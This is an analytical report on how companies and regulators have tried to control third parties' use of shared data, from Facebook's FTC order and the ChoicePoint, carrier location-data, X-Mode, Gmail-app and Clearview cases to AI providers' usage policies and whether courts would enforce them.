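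The order does little about data that has already left Facebook. When a user deletes information, Facebook must block outside access to it within 30 days, but only on servers that Facebook controls. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2020, so there is no comparable measurement of developers' behaviour under the new rules.

### What happened next

Facebook began investigating apps in March 2018, before it agreed to the new order. In September 2019, before the order took effect, it announced that it had suspended tens of thousands of them. The suspended apps belonged to only about 400 developers, and many were test versions that had never gone live, so the total is a poor measure of how much misuse Facebook found.

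According to Smalley, Judge Mathew found that the same investigation was "willfully ineffective", partly because senior managers wanted to keep costs down. The judge also found that the poor records and lack of vetting alleged in 2019 had made a thorough investigation impossible. Facebook had also promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but Hendricks reported that it notified users about only two apps out of thousands.

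The first notable lapse under the new order came to light in July 2020, when Facebook disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive some data about people who had not used their apps for 90 days. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off this data. It said it had fixed the fault the day after finding it. Facebook found and disclosed the fault itself, which was an improvement on the Cambridge Analytica affair, but it had still failed to enforce a simple limit that software could have applied automatically.

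#### The FTC tries to rewrite the order

In May 2023, the FTC issued Facebook an order to show cause, which required the company to explain why the agency should not change the existing order. The new assessor had reported several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, and the FTC said these posed substantial risks to the public. PwC's earlier reports had been favourable, so the stricter assessment rules seem to have made a difference.

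The FTC also accused Facebook of violating its orders through the 90-day failure and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed to ban the company from making money from minors' data and to limit its use of facial recognition (The Record, *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*). Other proposals would have strengthened existing duties, including monitoring third parties. At a hearing before the commissioners in November 2024, a lawyer for Meta said the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations (FTC, 2024).

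Since then, the main dispute has been over who may change the order. The 2019 settlement consists of a short court order and a much longer FTC order attached to it. The court kept jurisdiction over the "construction, modification, and enforcement" of its own order. Meta says this means only the court can revise the attached terms. The FTC says the FTC Act lets it modify its own orders, including the attached one.

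Judge Kelly first sided with the FTC, ruling that he had not kept jurisdiction over the attached order, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Meta appealed, and in November 2023 it also brought a separate constitutional challenge to the FTC's proceeding. In March 2024, the appeals court refused to halt the proceeding while that challenge continued. Mehrotra (2024) reported that the judges thought none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed.

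Meta then won on jurisdiction in May 2025, when the appeals court reversed Judge Kelly because of a provision in the settlement, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The ruling required Kelly to consider Meta's objections but did not decide whether the FTC could change the terms.

Meta again asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and the government opposed the request in April 2026. The government argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its own orders, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reported. He does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

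More than three and a half years after proposing changes to the order, the FTC has not made them. The existing duties remain in force, but a regulator that wants to add duties as technology changes may have to wait years. Clearer wording in 2019 about who could modify the attached terms might have prevented much of this delay.

### Costs for researchers and competitors

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook sharply restricted its API, and many academics lost data they had used to study the platform. The restrictions also made it harder to check on Facebook and its developers. Farooqi and colleagues complained that outside researchers lacked Facebook's records of API requests and faced strict limits on collecting data automatically.

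A consent order can give a company another reason to exclude researchers, or at least an excuse. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said it had acted in line with its privacy programme under the FTC order. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau replied that the order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A future order could reduce the problem by requiring the company to give approved researchers secure access.

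A platform can also use its developer rules against competitors. In a separate antitrust case in December 2020, the FTC alleged that Facebook had offered important APIs only to apps that agreed neither to compete with it nor to promote other social networks. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in 2013, Facebook allegedly shut down the API that would have let Vine users find their Facebook friends there. If that account is right, Facebook could act quickly against a developer when its own business was at stake.

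In January 2022, before trial, the judge rejected the FTC's claim about Facebook's API rules, which Facebook had dropped in 2018 and had last enforced years earlier, but let the agency proceed against Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The court rejected the rest of the case in November 2025, finding that Meta had no monopoly power in social media. The FTC appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in August 2026, when a business group filed a brief supporting Meta (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026).

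The 2019 order offers competitors only limited protection. If Facebook accuses a rival of breaking its privacy rules, it must base the punishment on the seriousness of the breach, the rival's conduct and history, and the law. But this requirement covers only "platform terms", which the order defines as rules about the privacy, confidentiality or integrity of users' data. The order would not restrict how Facebook enforced a rule that explicitly forbade developers to compete with it.

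## Which controls worked when other companies gave third parties access to data?

In the five cases below, ending access to data or removing sensitive details before sharing it worked best, and contractual promises worked least well. Identity checks can keep out impostors, but they do little to stop a genuine customer from putting the data to a new use. The cases are not a representative sample, and most became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often any control succeeds.

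### ChoicePoint: impostors with accounts

ChoicePoint, a data broker, sold personal information to more than 50,000 businesses, including banks, landlords, debt collectors and private investigators. Its records contained Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and credit histories. To open an account, a business had to submit documents showing that it was genuine and had a lawful reason to buy. ChoicePoint assured the public that every customer passed a "rigorous credentialing process".

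ChoicePoint had stricter legal duties than Facebook. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company may supply a credit report only for a "permissible purpose", such as assessing a loan application. It must make reasonable efforts to verify each new customer's identity and stated purpose, and refuse to supply the report if it has reasonable grounds to expect some other use.

Identity thieves got ChoicePoint accounts by posing as businesses. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) alleged that the company approved applications despite obvious warning signs. Some applicants gave an apartment or a commercial mail drop as their business address. Others left their last name blank, supplied tax papers for a registration that had just lapsed, or sent applications for several supposedly separate companies from one fax machine. ChoicePoint's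 own reports linked some applicants to possible fraud involving another person's Social Security number.

ChoicePoint also missed signs of fraud after it approved customers. One customer that claimed to lease apartments ordered far more credit reports than it had apartments. Another had a disconnected telephone and a wrong address, and paid only with money orders from several issuers. Law enforcement subpoenas had alerted ChoicePoint to fraudulent accounts since 2001. The company also did not audit customers such as lawyers and private investigators, who often have both lawful and unlawful reasons for wanting a report.

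California law required ChoicePoint to tell people that criminals might have their data, and it began doing so in February 2005. ChoicePoint eventually notified 163,000 people. The criminals had obtained nearly 10,000 credit reports, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed.

ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting the charges. It paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The credit reporting law allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offence. If a court had counted each of the 10,000 reports as one violation, the maximum would have been about $25 million, so the actual penalty was roughly 40% of the maximum. The compensation was about $31 for each person notified, or $6,250 for each known case of identity theft.

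The order required ChoicePoint to verify customers' identities, visit certain business premises, and audit how customers used credit reports. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, said the company also had to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers used the data as their applications stated, according to Computerwoche's *US government fines ChoicePoint $10M for data breach*. An outside professional had to audit ChoicePoint's security every two years until 2026. ChoicePoint had separately announced that it was rechecking broad categories of customers and masking or shortening Social Security and driver's licence numbers.

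In 2009, the FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had broken the order within about two years. In April 2008, the company turned off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases, and nobody noticed for four months. During that time, an unknown person searched the database for 30 days and exposed the data of 13,750 people. ChoicePoint found and reported the breach, then paid $275,000, or $20 per person affected, and agreed to send the FTC detailed reports every two months for two years.

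This lapse was a failure to monitor a database. The FTC did not allege that the intruder had posed as a business or that fake businesses had opened accounts again, which is some reason to think the stricter checks reduced the original fraud. But a lack of new charges is weak evidence, since Facebook went six years without any while its developers misused friends' data. The FTC also published no count of rejected applicants or of customers that audits caught misusing reports.

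### Mobile carriers: consent at the end of a chain

Until 2019, the largest US mobile carriers sold access to their customers' locations for services such as roadside assistance. AT&T and T-Mobile each sold it to two aggregators, which resold it to other companies. Including the aggregators, 88 companies had access to AT&T's data and 75 to T-Mobile's.

The carriers relied on the companies at the end of the chain to obtain consent from phone owners instead of asking them directly. They imposed this requirement through flow-down clauses. The carriers' contracts made the aggregators responsible for monitoring consent, and the aggregators had their own contracts with the companies they supplied.

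The carriers did more checking than Facebook had. AT&T approved each use in advance and claimed to verify daily that every request had a matching consent record. T-Mobile required a questionnaire about each company's proposed use, consent process and security, then issued an identification number for each approved use. AT&T also conducted five reviews and disclosed the results of two, which showed that both aggregators had broken security requirements and that some consent records were incomplete. T-Mobile's two assessments concluded that the aggregators were obtaining consent properly.

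#### How a sheriff tracked phones

A carrier could see a consent record or an identification number but could not tell whether anyone had consented. Securus, which provided phone services to prisons, exploited this weakness. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, described how in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against AT&T.

1. Securus had approval to locate phones for a service that handled collect calls from prisoners.
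2. It also offered police and prison officials a service for finding phones without their owners' knowledge. AT&T had never reviewed this service.
3. An official entered a phone number, uploaded a document, and ticked a box certifying that the document authorised the search. Securus supplied the location immediately, whatever the document contained.
4. The request reached AT&T with a consent record identical to those from the approved service, so AT&T could not tell the two apart.

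Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, submitted thousands of requests to the service and used it to locate hundreds of people without legal authority. The documents he uploaded included his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages from training materials. He pleaded guilty in November 2018 to charges that included fraud.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against T-Mobile recounts that in 2017 an outsider told the carrier that a company was tracking phones for bail bond businesses. T-Mobile traced the data to LocateUrCell, which had approval only to help people find their own missing phones. LocationSmart, one of the aggregators, had asked LocateUrCell for records proving consent and cut it off when it did not respond. That request exposed misuse that routine checks had missed. T-Mobile then sought assurances from LocationSmart and reminded it to report violations, but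 kept the system that had allowed the deception.

*The New York Times* revealed the Securus service in May 2018. AT&T and T-Mobile cut off Securus that month but kept selling location data to others. In January 2019, the news site Motherboard reported that it had paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone, using data that had passed through MicroBilt, another approved company. Again, T-Mobile could not distinguish the unauthorised requests from permitted ones. T-Mobile's programme ended 275 days after the *Times* article, and AT&T's ended after 323 days.

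#### The fines and the courts

In April 2024, the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, which had since merged with T-Mobile, $12 million (FCC, 2024). The FCC had warned carriers in 2007 that contracts did not remove the extra risk of giving customer data to outsiders. It found that AT&T's safeguards "relied almost entirely upon contractual agreement" and that AT&T could not compel Securus to cooperate with its investigation.

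AT&T argued that its safeguards exceeded industry guidelines and that the case involved one errant company with one bad customer, but the MicroBilt affair undermined the second claim. AT&T also said the FCC had ignored the social cost of ending useful services. It had a point, since roadside assistance and fraud prevention both use location data. But the FCC pointed out that AT&T could have verified consent directly with its customers, which might have preserved some of the services.

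The size of the fines depended on how many companies kept access and for how long. The FCC cut T-Mobile's fine by $11.55 million after the carrier showed that the agency had counted eight companies twice and got some cut-off dates wrong. This method gives a carrier a reason to end companies' access quickly. But nearly six years passed between the *Times* article and the fines, and by then all the programmes had closed.

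The carriers paid the fines and then challenged them, arguing that the FCC had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in many civil cases. The appeals courts split in 2025, with the Fifth Circuit cancelling AT&T's fine and the Second Circuit upholding Verizon's. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the orders against Sprint and T-Mobile, according to EPIC's *DC Circuit Affirms FCC Privacy Authorities in Location Data Action Against Sprint/T-Mobile* (2025).

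The Supreme Court resolved the conflict in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* in June 2026. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the FCC may issue such fines without a jury because its orders create no obligation to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury. Until a court orders payment, the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company. The Court affirmed the Verizon ruling and sent AT&T's case back to the Fifth Circuit. It did not decide whether the carriers' safeguards had been adequate.

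The FCC can still issue fines, but the ruling may make them less of a deterrent. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggested that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a lawsuit, which the Justice Department may never bring. Litigation costs and damage to their reputation may still persuade some to pay. The ruling probably matters less for FTC consent orders, because the government already has to ask a court for penalties when a company breaks one.

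Misuse through the carriers' programmes stopped because the programmes ended. The contracts, approvals and consent records did little to prevent it. Cutting off individual offenders helped only after someone had identified them, and in all three known cases the carrier first learned of the problem from outsiders.

### X-Mode and other brokers: policing the buyer

Location data stayed on the market after the carriers closed their programmes, because phone apps collect it too. X-Mode Social, later renamed Outlogic, gathered locations through software that developers built into their apps. It sold the data to hundreds of clients, including property and finance companies and private government contractors. Each record included a phone's advertising identifier, so buyers could track one device from place to place.

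X-Mode's contracts restricted what buyers could do with the data. In January 2024 the FTC alleged that these restrictions were not enough and that at least two buyers had broken them by reselling data. The agency also said that until May 2023 X-Mode had no policy for removing sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship, from the raw data it sold.

X-Mode objected that its contracts had always banned buyers from linking its data to sensitive locations, and that the FTC had found no instance of misuse. Unauthorised resale is itself misuse, but the FTC did not identify anyone whom a buyer had harmed. The FTC argued that selling such data made harm likely and that X-Mode could not rely on contracts to prevent it.

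The FTC's order, which became final in April 2024, banned X-Mode from selling sensitive location data. The company also had to keep a list of sensitive places and check that its suppliers had obtained consent. For the data it could still sell, it had to adopt procedures to stop buyers from identifying people's homes or linking phones to political protests or to services for LGBTQ+ people. If it found that a buyer had shared data in breach of contract, it had to tell the FTC.

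X-Mode must police its buyers, but it cannot see what they do with a file after delivery. It can write stricter contracts, ask questions, and perhaps conduct audits, but the carriers' experience suggests that a dishonest buyer could get past most of these checks. The sales ban does not depend on the buyer's honesty, because the buyer never receives the records of clinic visits. Some risk remains, since the place where a phone spends each night usually reveals where its owner lives.

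The FTC imposed related restrictions on other brokers. A 2024 order barred InMarket from selling any precise location data. Orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla became final in January 2025. That month, Gravy's parent company disclosed that an intruder had accessed Gravy's files. Rules for buyers could not have prevented the intrusion, but holding less data would have limited the damage.

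The broker orders imposed new duties, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of buyers' behaviour before and after them that would show whether misuse has fallen yet. The bans should reduce the supply of sensitive data from these companies, though buyers may be able to get it from brokers not under an order.

### Google: reviewing apps before they read email

Google lets outside developers build apps that read and manage users' Gmail if the user agrees. In July 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of some of these developers had read users' messages. Employees of the marketing company Return Path, one of the developers, had read about 8,000 emails to help train its software. Users had agreed to give the apps access, but many probably did not expect a person to read their mail.

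In October 2018, without an order from a regulator, Google announced that apps requesting its most sensitive Gmail permissions, which it calls restricted scopes, would have to meet new conditions from January 2019.

- The app must have an approved kind of purpose, such as reading, backing up or organising email.
- It may request only the permissions it needs.
- The developer may not sell the data or use it for advertising or market research, and employees may read messages only in limited circumstances, such as when the user agrees to it.
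- If the app sends data to the developer's own servers, an outside assessor must test its security, and the developer must repeat the assessment regularly.

Google reviews the app before granting access and can withhold the permissions, instead of relying on the developer's promise to behave afterwards. Facebook had no such check when Kogan registered his quiz. Google initially estimated that an assessment would cost between $15,000 and $75,000, or more. Large companies could easily afford this, but it was a heavy burden for small developers and hobbyists, whose apps were not necessarily riskier. Google later introduced different levels of assessment.

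IFTTT, a service that links apps, withdrew most of its Gmail functions in March 2019 rather than rebuild them to meet Google's rules. This reduced the amount of email data that left Google, but it does not show that IFTTT had misused any.

The outside assessment covers less than the rules do. An assessor can discover whether a hacker could break into the developer's servers, but may learn little about whether the developer sells the data it collects. A developer with excellent security could still hide how it shares users' data. In 2019 the FTC accused Unrollme, an app that helped people unsubscribe from mailing lists, of hiding that it shared users' purchase receipts with its parent company, which used them in market research products.

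In February 2020 Motherboard reported that several popular email apps were still selling products based on data from users' inboxes. It did not establish that the apps had broken Google's rules, but the report is a reason not to assume that Google's review ended the practice. Google has not published a measure of misuse before and after it introduced the review. An experiment with planted messages, like the one Farooqi and colleagues ran on Facebook apps, would be a good way to get one. Google's scheme has clearly narrowed access and probably improved security, but its effect on misuse is still unknown.

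### Clearview AI: data taken without an account

Clearview AI automatically collected photographs from public web pages without asking the platforms for access. It turned each face into a numerical pattern and sold a search tool that could match a new photograph to the collection. When *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020, Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images from sites including Facebook, YouTube and Venmo.

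The platforms' terms prohibited this kind of collection. Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and Venmo sent letters demanding that Clearview stop, and Twitter also told it to delete what it had taken. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that it had a constitutional right to use public information. By 2023 he claimed a database of 30 billion images, ten times as many as when the letters went out. The platforms had no Clearview account to close, and they had not recovered the copied images.

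Clearview also controlled its own customers poorly at first. It said its tool was for law enforcement, but in February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained a client list that included retailers such as Macy's and Walmart. Many organisations had used free trials, and some managers did not know that their employees had accounts.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and several other organisations sued Clearview in Illinois in May 2020 under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting people's face patterns. Clearview settled in May 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed never again to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed to stop serving Illinois police for five years and to stop offering free trials to police officers without their employers' approval.

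The settlement required Clearview to decline sales and close accounts. Clearview controlled both, and they are much easier to verify than whether thousands of customers behave well. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete its whole database, and most police forces and federal agencies could still use the tool.

It is uncertain how much the settlement itself reduced private use, because Clearview had told a court in May 2020 that it was already closing private customers' accounts. Litigation probably prompted those closures, and the settlement made them harder to reverse. The letters did not reduce collection or create lasting control over sales.

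### Comparing the controls

Outsiders exposed the misuse in most of these cases. ChoicePoint received subpoenas, the carriers heard from a tipster and reporters, and newspapers drew attention to Gmail apps and Clearview. This may partly reflect the choice of cases, since misuse that a company finds and quietly stops rarely becomes public. But the carriers had contracts, reviews and daily checks in place and still learned of the misuse from outsiders.

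| Control | Where companies used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only | Carriers, X-Mode | Did not stop forbidden uses or resale; Clearview ignored platforms' terms that it had no account under |
| Identity check | ChoicePoint | Failed when staff ignored warning signs; stricter checks may have reduced fraud |
| Purpose check | Carriers, Google | Approved companies misled the carriers about later requests; effect at Google unmeasured |
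| Narrower data | ChoicePoint, X-Mode, Google | Limits what a dishonest recipient can misuse; no before-and-after measurement |
| Audit | ChoicePoint, carriers, Google | Found some security and record-keeping faults; little evidence that it caught misuse |
| Cut-off | Carriers, Clearview | Ended supply to those affected, usually late; could not recall data and sometimes ended useful services |

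## What do AI usage policies require of developers, and can they be enforced in court?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ban many of the same serious harms, such as fraud, malware and child sexual abuse material. They allow some consequential uses, such as automated decisions about jobs or credit, only if a person supervises. A provider can probably enforce most of these rules against a customer who accepted them, but it would seldom recover enough to justify suing. The ban on training competing models is legally weaker than the safety rules. Providers therefore rely mainly on suspending accounts.

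### What the policies ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. All three forbid violent extremism, non-consensual intimate images, helping people harm themselves, and attempts to get around the provider's safeguards.

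The companies' policies differ on uses that are controversial but usually legal. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic and Google focus on deception, so a candidate could apparently use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write an honest leaflet for 100,000 households. Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about sexual content. It forbids all erotic chats, while OpenAI's list of banned uses covers sexual violence, non-consensual images and anything involving minors.

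#### Uses allowed with conditions

OpenAI requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment, credit and medicine. It also says developers must involve a licensed professional if their product gives tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice. Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights in similar fields.

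Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. In eleven areas, including medicine, lending and hiring, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. If the model controls a machine that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed or force. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. For example, an insurer could let Claude pay a claim in full, but would need a qualified person to review a decision to pay only half.

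These conditions can change quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited its high-risk rules to outputs that consumers see. The current policy has no such limit and expressly covers ranking job candidates and evaluating workers, which employers usually do out of those people's sight.

OpenAI also changed when it checks developers. According to its policy's changelog, in October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval through its App Review process, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. Four years earlier, Google had made the opposite change, deciding to review Gmail apps before giving them access. OpenAI still requires prior approval in some cases, including national security work and services that let third parties use its models directly, but not for ordinary apps that use a model to power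 their own features.

### How much the policies differ

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers as they stood in April 2024. Reading them line by line, he found 127 categories of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, OpenAI's listed 46, and the policy of the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute listed six. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, but weapons appeared in only seven. Klyman took the prominence of misinformation as a sign that some developers worry more about politics and reputation than about the severity of harm.

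The counts are a better measure of how explicit a policy is than of how strict it is. Klyman recorded a category only when the wording was nearly identical, and all 30 policies also had a general ban on illegal content, so a developer that never mentioned malware might still have forbidden it.

The differences matter most to cloud companies that sell many developers' models. Klyman calculated how often each pair of policies agreed on whether to name a category. Anthropic's policy agreed less than 60% of the time with that of each other developer whose models Amazon sold, so each pair differed on at least 51 of the 127 categories. Amazon could enforce a separate policy for each model, or apply the strictest rule in every category to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built tools to enforce separate policies, and thought applying the strictest rules to every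 model would be difficult.

He also found that developers disclosed little about enforcement. Of 14 companies that had supplied information for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in May 2024, ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. OpenAI's published policy now offers appeals, but disclosure in general has not improved much. The 2025 edition of the index gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and found them especially secretive about how people used their models after release. That edition used revised criteria, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

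### Excluded customers and competitors

Some providers bar certain customers from using their models for any purpose. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not buy Anthropic's commercial services, and that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. Some of the excluded companies had obtained access through foreign subsidiaries.

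In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* announced a ban on any organisation controlled by companies from an unsupported region, including any they own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. For example, a Singapore software firm 60% owned by a Beijing company may not use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. The rule also affects customers who buy through cloud companies, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

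All three providers also try to stop customers from using their models to build rivals. OpenAI widened its ban in November 2026. Customers may not use its models to write training data for a substitute model, grade that model's answers, or choose which examples it learns from. The ban applies even if someone else does the training. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development and benchmarking.

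Anthropic's ban is broader in one respect, because its policy forbids using outputs to train any AI model without permission. Read literally, that would cover a small spam filter trained on messages Claude labelled. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also forbid customers from building a competing product or service. A May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developing competing models, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists a similar ban in the 2026 version.

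By 2024, six of the 30 developers Klyman studied explicitly prohibited training on their models' outputs, and another 16 prohibited building a competing service. These bans protect the provider's business, although OpenAI also cites the safety risk of distillation.

### A chatbot for schools

A start-up that sells a homework chatbot to schools could not build it on Google's Gemini API, because the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to use the API in any service that people under 18 are likely to use. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 let minors use its services only with a parent's or guardian's consent, but a new version replaced it in January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer follows additional guidelines.

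Suppose the start-up chooses Claude and buys access through a cloud company. The promises then run as follows.

1. Anthropic has a contract with the cloud company that lets it offer Claude. Such contracts often restrict how people may use the model, but they are private, and Klyman could not tell how far they altered the published policies.
2. The start-up accepts the cloud company's terms and, in many cases, a set from the model's owner too. Anthropic's terms for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, forbid them to train competing models and limit them and their users to supported countries.
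3. The start-up answers for the schools and pupils. Under Anthropic's standard commercial terms, which it uses for direct customers, the customer and its users must both follow the usage policy, and the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. The start-up therefore needs matching rules in its contract with each school.
4. The school sets rules for its pupils. Even if each pupil clicks to accept the start-up's terms, minors can cancel most contracts under US law, so school discipline is likely to matter more than the contract.

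| Party | What it promised | To whom | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | To follow its private contract | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Start-up | To keep itself and its users within the policy | Cloud company and, usually, Anthropic | Either of them |
| School | To follow the start-up's terms | Start-up | Start-up |
| Pupil | To follow school rules | School | School or start-up |

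The wording in step 3 determines how much risk the start-up takes on. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made customers promise that they would "not permit" end users to break its policies, and the version distributed by the reseller Carahsoft contains the same clause. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* require the customer to "ensure" that its users comply. A developer that promises to ensure compliance may be in breach when one pupil misbehaves, however well it drafted its own rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a more literal flow-down clause for synthetic voices, which requires the customer to make its end users disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

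If a pupil uses the chatbot to write threats to a classmate, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend the start-up because "any User" has broken the policy, which would cut off every school the start-up serves. Anthropic could instead ask the start-up to remove the pupil, but it could not close the account itself, because the account is only on the start-up's system. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let OpenAI make this kind of request and suspend the end user's account if the customer didn't act promptly. However, OpenAI can suspend only accounts on its own products, not logins that a start-up created.

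Anthropic says its usage policy applies to end users of other companies' products. But a company cannot bind people to a contract just by saying it applies to them, so Anthropic probably has no contract claim against an end user who never agreed to the policy.

A school could avoid the start-up and the cloud company by signing Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*. That would leave fewer parties between Anthropic and the user. But those terms let a school give access only to its own employees, for educational purposes, so it could not offer the service to pupils.

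### Licences for models that anyone can download

The start-up could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Twelve of the developers in Klyman's study released the weights of their main model while forbidding certain uses, often in a licence. The developer could declare that the start-up had lost its licence, but could not recall the copy or see the start-up's requests.

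The legal basis for enforcement is also weak. These licences generally rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Klyman also reported an argument that the restrictions stop working as a model changes hands, because recipients need not enforce them against the next recipient and the original developer cannot sue that next recipient. If so, the start-up could give the model to a school, and the school could use it in ways the licence forbids with little risk of being sued by the developer.

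Open-weight developers nevertheless listed slightly more prohibited uses on average than closed developers (24.5 against 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer loses little by banning a use if it cannot enforce the ban against individuals. The licences may still influence companies whose lawyers want to avoid a dispute. Other developers attached no use restrictions, including the French company Mistral and xAI, which released Mixtral and Grok-1 respectively under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

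### Could a provider win in court?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, the best-known sceptics, observed that people regularly broke AI companies' terms, yet no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. They thought the companies had good reason to hold back, because copyright probably does not protect what the terms cover and other claims have their own weaknesses.

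#### Breach of contract

A developer who accepts a provider's terms, receives an API key and pays for it has almost certainly made a contract. The provider may also be able to prove a breach fairly easily if it has kept the developer's requests. It is harder to say what remedy a court would award.

Fraud and harassment mainly injure people outside the contract, and a court normally awards damages only for the provider's own loss. Anthropic's terms also limit what either side can recover to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the start-up had paid $6,000 a month, Anthropic could claim at most:

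12 × $6,000 = $72,000

A dispute between companies could easily cost more than that. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar limit but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a customer who broke the rules deliberately faced greater risk.

Both companies exempt the customer's duty to cover certain third-party claims from the limit. If a third party sues Anthropic because a customer or its users broke the usage policy, the customer must pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment. In the school example, the threatened classmate's family might sue Anthropic, which could then require the start-up to pay unless Anthropic's own wrongdoing had caused the claim. This duty gives an established company a strong reason to control its users, but it does much less to deter a fraudster or a start-up with no money.

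Few disputes over usage policies would reach a judge. Anthropic and its American customers must take most disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, though either side may ask a court for an injunction. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required arbitration. Public rulings on the policies could therefore remain rare even if providers enforced them regularly.

#### What the scraping cases decided

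Courts have ruled more often on website terms that forbid scraping, and those cases show when such terms bind someone.

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff, including who might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. In April 2022, a federal appeals court in California let hiQ continue for the time being, because the main US anti-hacking law probably did not apply to pages that anyone could view. LinkedIn did better on contract. In November 2022, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who created fake accounts, although some of hiQ's defences remained to be tried. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

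Meta sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data, and lost its contract claim in January 2024. The judge ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms applied only to people using their accounts. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data was logged in when it collected the data, so the terms did not forbid the scraping. Meta dropped the case the following month.

These two rulings are fairly encouraging for AI providers. A customer needs an account or key to send requests to a commercial API, so it would struggle to argue, as Bright Data did, that it was only a visitor. But the Meta decision is less encouraging about anyone who isn't a customer. A company that trains a model on chatbot answers it found on a public website may never have agreed to the chatbot provider's terms.

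In May 2024, another judge in California dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of public posts that its users owned. Federal copyright law determines who may prevent copying, and the judge held that it preempted, or overrode, X's attempt to create a similar right for itself under state law, including contract law.

Preemption is the main threat to the ban on training competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI give customers whatever rights they have in the outputs, so a provider that sues over training on those outputs is in much the same position as X. The provider could reply that it is restricting use of a paid service rather than copying of a work. It could also cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case in which another federal appeals court enforced a contract restricting the use of an uncopyrighted telephone directory. Courts remain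 divided on the question.

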